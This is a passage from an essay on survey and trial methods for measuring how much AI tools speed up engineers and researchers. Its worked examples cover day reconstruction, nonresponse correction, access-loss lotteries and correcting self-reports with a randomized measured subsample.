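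The day reconstruction method, which Daniel Kahneman and colleagues introduced in 2004, takes less effort than a running diary. People divide the previous day into episodes, note when each began and ended, and answer questions about each one. Kahneman's team used it to study how people felt during the day, but the format also suits questions about AI. Because the episodes must fit into one day, people can't report working times that add up to 150%, the most common error in METR's 2026 survey.

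For each episode, a survey could ask how long the work would have taken without AI, and whether the person would have done it at all. Suppose a researcher reports an eight-hour day:

| Episode | Time spent | Estimated time without AI | Would have done it without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding an experiment | 3 hours | 6 hours | Yes |
| Building a dashboard | 1 hour | 10 hours | No |
| Meetings and reading | 4 hours | 4 hours | Yes |

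The whole day's work would have taken 20 hours, so her uplift on new tasks is 2.5x. If the dashboard was worthless, she did ten hours of useful work in eight, an uplift of 1.25x. She might have given either figure in answer to a single question about productivity, and nobody would have known which uplift she meant. The episodes separate the two, so the format can reduce the error that comes from people answering different questions.

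A time log can't show how long a task would have taken without AI. The developers in METR's first trial logged their time on every task and still misjudged AI's effect. Their forecasts for individual tasks were about as far off as their overall estimate afterward. Estimates made right after each task might be more accurate, but METR didn't ask for any.

Amy Deng's colleagues estimated their speedup within a day of the work, but the accuracy of those estimates is unknown because there was no comparison without AI. The diaries in Butler and colleagues' Copilot trial also lacked recorded times for comparable tasks with and without AI.

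### Showing people their errors

Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld found that people predict durations better once they know how long a task really took. A company could apply this to AI by having engineers forecast how long each task will take with and without AI, randomly assigning the task to one of the two conditions, and later showing them the recorded times. Nobody appears to have tested whether such feedback improves engineers' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work.

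Each task gives an engineer only one time, either with AI or without it. If she forecast 60 minutes with AI and took 90, she learns that this forecast was too low, but the task might also have taken longer than she expected without AI. She needs many tasks done with AI and many done without it before she can judge the difference.

Suppose that after dividing each recorded time by its forecast without AI, the results still typically vary by a factor of two (a standard deviation of 0.7 in natural logarithms). With n tasks in each condition, the standard error of her measured uplift is

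0.7 × √(2/n)

With eight tasks of each kind, the standard error is 0.35. A doubling of speed is 0.69 in logarithms, about twice the standard error, so the developer could learn within a few weeks whether AI makes her about twice as fast. But a 19% slowdown is only 0.17. To detect it with the same confidence, she would need about 130 tasks of each kind, far more than any developer in METR's trial completed, and the tools would probably change before she finished them.

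A company could show every engineer her team's average result. That average would be more reliable than individual results, but the engineers might simply repeat it in the next survey, as METR's own staff may have done with the result of the 2025 trial. The company should therefore base its feedback on recent work with the same tools, and take new measurements to check whether engineers have learned to judge their own work.

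### Managers, forecasters and people who don't reply

METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers to estimate AI uplift, but no experiment has shown that managers estimate it better than the people who use the tools. Managers can see what a whole team delivers and what the tools cost, but not what the team would have delivered without AI.

Survey respondents may also have a stake in the answer. Platformer suggests that managers benefit from feeling productive with AI, whereas workers may suspect that they are helping to replace themselves. According to the software vendor Rework, nearly 750 executives in a 2026 study reported perceiving larger gains than they had measured. The study attributes the gap to a delay before the gains appear in revenue. That may be right, but executives who overestimated the gains would probably think the same thing.

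*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* calculates that tasks in METR's first trial took about 56% longer with AI than the developers had expected. By the same arithmetic, they took about 95% longer than the economists had expected. Familiarity with the work seems to have helped a little more than expertise in economics. Greenblatt would prefer to survey employees who understand the different kinds of uplift. They might avoid answering the wrong question, but they would still have to judge how fast they work without AI.

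A company could decide whose estimates to use by asking managers, staff and informed forecasters to predict the result of the same trial, then choosing the group that comes closest. It would have to repeat the comparison, since a group can come closest once by luck.

People who don't reply cause a different problem. Imagine a company with 1,000 technical staff in which 130 answer a survey and report a geometric mean of 4x. If the other 870 would have reported 2x, the figure for the whole company is

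4^0.13 × 2^0.87 ≈ 2.2

To correct for nonresponse, the company could randomly choose 50 of the 870 staff who didn't reply, give them paid time to answer, and keep asking until nearly all of them do. Their answers would represent all 870, which more replies from the kind of people who already answered would not. The survey would then reflect what staff as a whole believe about AI, including any mistakes they share.

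### Losing access by lottery

Some economists trust people's choices more than their survey answers. METR has suggested taking away some respondents' AI tools for a month in its next survey. In a standard version of this design, each person names the lowest payment she would accept for losing access, and the researchers then draw an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she takes the money and loses the tools. Otherwise, she keeps the tools and receives no payment.

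The developer has no reason to misstate her price. Suppose a month of using AI tools is worth $3,000 to her. If she asks for $6,000 and the offer is $5,000, she keeps the tools and misses a gain of $2,000. If she asks for $1,000 and the offer is $2,000, she has to give up the tools for less than they are worth to her. Economists have used similar methods to measure how much people value Facebook, but METR's proposal seems to be the first for AI tools at work.

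The price a developer would pay for AI tools shows how much she wants them, which isn't the same as how much they raise her productivity. She may pay to avoid tedious work, or because she wrongly believes that AI makes her faster. Asking her employer for a price, as METR also suggests, would remove the first distortion but not the second, since the employer may share her belief.

The month without AI could be more useful to researchers than the price the lottery reveals. If the company records everyone's work, it can compare the people who lost access with those who kept it. But people who name low prices are more likely to lose access, and they may be the ones AI helps least. To avoid this, the researchers could offer a few randomly chosen people a sum that almost anyone would accept, such as $20,000, and compare only those people with another random group that receives no offer. Ten such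 offers would cost up to $200,000, and a comparison based on ten people would still be imprecise.

### Dividing by 1.5

It would be much cheaper to correct existing surveys for the error that METR found in 2025. But that error can be written in several ways. The developers reported a speedup factor of 1.25 and had a measured one of 0.84, so they overstated the factor by a ratio of about 1.5, or by 0.41. In terms of time saved, they were wrong by 39 percentage points. All three corrections give the right answer for that trial, but they disagree about everything else:

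| | Reported factor | Divided by 1.5 | Minus 0.41 | Time saving reduced by 39 points | Measured factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff, Mythos Preview | 4 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 1.6 | not measured |
| Freelancers in Peng and colleagues' Copilot trial | 1.54 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.96 | 2.26 |
| Forecasts in Yu and colleagues' chatbot study | 2.29 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.09 |

The corrected figure for Anthropic's fourfold estimate could be anywhere between 1.6x and 3.6x, depending on which form of the error carries over. A labor acceleration of 1.6x would speed up overall AI progress by about 19% under Greenblatt's rough formula, and one of 3.6x would speed it up by about 65%.

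The other two rows apply the corrections to cases where someone measured the result. Every correction makes the freelancers' estimate less accurate and the chatbot forecasts more accurate, though not by enough. To correct its survey, a company needs to know how far off its own staff's estimates are when they use their current tools and answer its own question.

### Measuring a random subsample

The strongest design combines a survey with a small trial. The company surveys everyone, then measures uplift in a random subsample of respondents by randomly assigning which of their tasks they can do with AI. It uses the average difference between measured and reported uplift in this subsample to correct the result for everyone.

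Let R be a person's reported uplift and M her measured uplift, both as factors. With N people in the survey and n in the subsample,

log of corrected uplift = (average of log R over all N) + (average of log M − log R over the n)

The logarithms turn ratios into differences, so halving and doubling count as errors of equal size. The result is a geometric mean, which METR considers a reasonable summary if people's errors are multiplicative, for example if they tend to overstate any uplift by half.

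Suppose 400 people report a geometric mean of 4x, and the company measures 40 of them:

| | Factor | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by all 400 | 4.0 | 1.386 |
| Reported by the 40 | 4.2 | 1.435 |
| Measured for the 40 | 2.1 | 0.742 |
| Difference for the 40 | 0.5 | −0.693 |
| Corrected estimate for all 400 | 2.0 | 0.693 |

The 40 happened to report slightly more than the rest, and the method allows for that. It does not depend on whether people exaggerate, misjudge their speed or do both, because the measured difference reflects every reason a person's answer differs from the result.

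The standard error of the corrected logarithm is

s × √((1 − n/N)/n)

where s is the standard deviation of the individual differences. If s is 0.8, measuring 40 people gives a standard error of 0.12:

| People measured | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 1.2x to 3.3x |
| 40 | 0.12 | 1.6x to 2.5x |
| 100 | 0.07 | 1.7x to 2.3x |

s includes the noise in each person's measured uplift, and that noise is large when the person completes only a few tasks. It widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate.

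The survey may add little to this precision. The company could ignore the reports and use the 2.1x it measured for the 40. If measured and reported logarithms both have a standard deviation of 0.7, the standard error of that simpler estimate is 0.105, slightly better than 0.12. When the spreads are equal, adding the full survey helps only if the correlation between reported and measured uplift is above 0.5, and in this example it is about 0.35. Hornbæk and Law found an average correlation of 0.30 for judgements of speed.

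Statisticians can avoid the loss by giving the survey less weight when its answers are poor predictors. In the example, they would adjust the measured 2.1x by only about a third of the difference between the 40 people's reports and everyone's. The standard error falls to about 0.098, the same improvement they would get from measuring five more people.

The main reason to keep the survey is that a company can repeat it more often than the trial. Suppose staff report a 4x uplift when the trial measures 2x, and three months later the same staff report 6x. If they still overstate their uplift by a factor of two, the actual uplift has risen to 3x. But if a new model has made them more enthusiastic without making them faster, it is still 2x. Only another trial can distinguish these two cases, so the company should run one whenever it adopts a substantially better model.

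The survey and the trial also have to measure the same quantity. If the survey measures value and the trial measures speed, the correction combines developers' misjudgement with the difference between value and speed. The tasks people choose for a trial also probably fall between those they would do without AI and those they do with it, as METR says of its own trials. The company should ask about the time saved on a specified list of tasks and correct that answer. It would still have to estimate the value of the work separately.

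The largest obstacle is that some people refuse to work without AI, as many did in METR's late-2025 trial. Suppose ten of the 40 refuse, and the other 30 overstated their uplift by a factor of two. If the ten who refused had reported theirs accurately, the company's true uplift would be 2.4x. If they had overstated it by a factor of four, it would be 1.7x. Nothing in the trial shows which is right, and measuring more people doesn't narrow the range if a quarter of them still refuse. Replacing the ten with volunteers would make the subsample look complete, but the volunteers might overstate their uplift by a different amount than the people they replaced.

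A company has more ways to persuade developers to work without AI than METR had. It can make a few days without AI part of the job, move deadlines, and ensure that any lost output doesn't affect pay or performance reviews. It can also keep the period short, since people who won't give up AI for half their tasks over several months may accept two afternoons without it. METR expects such trials to become more expensive as AI improves, because working without it will take more extra effort. If some people still refuse, the company can publish how many did and the range of results under different assumptions about them.
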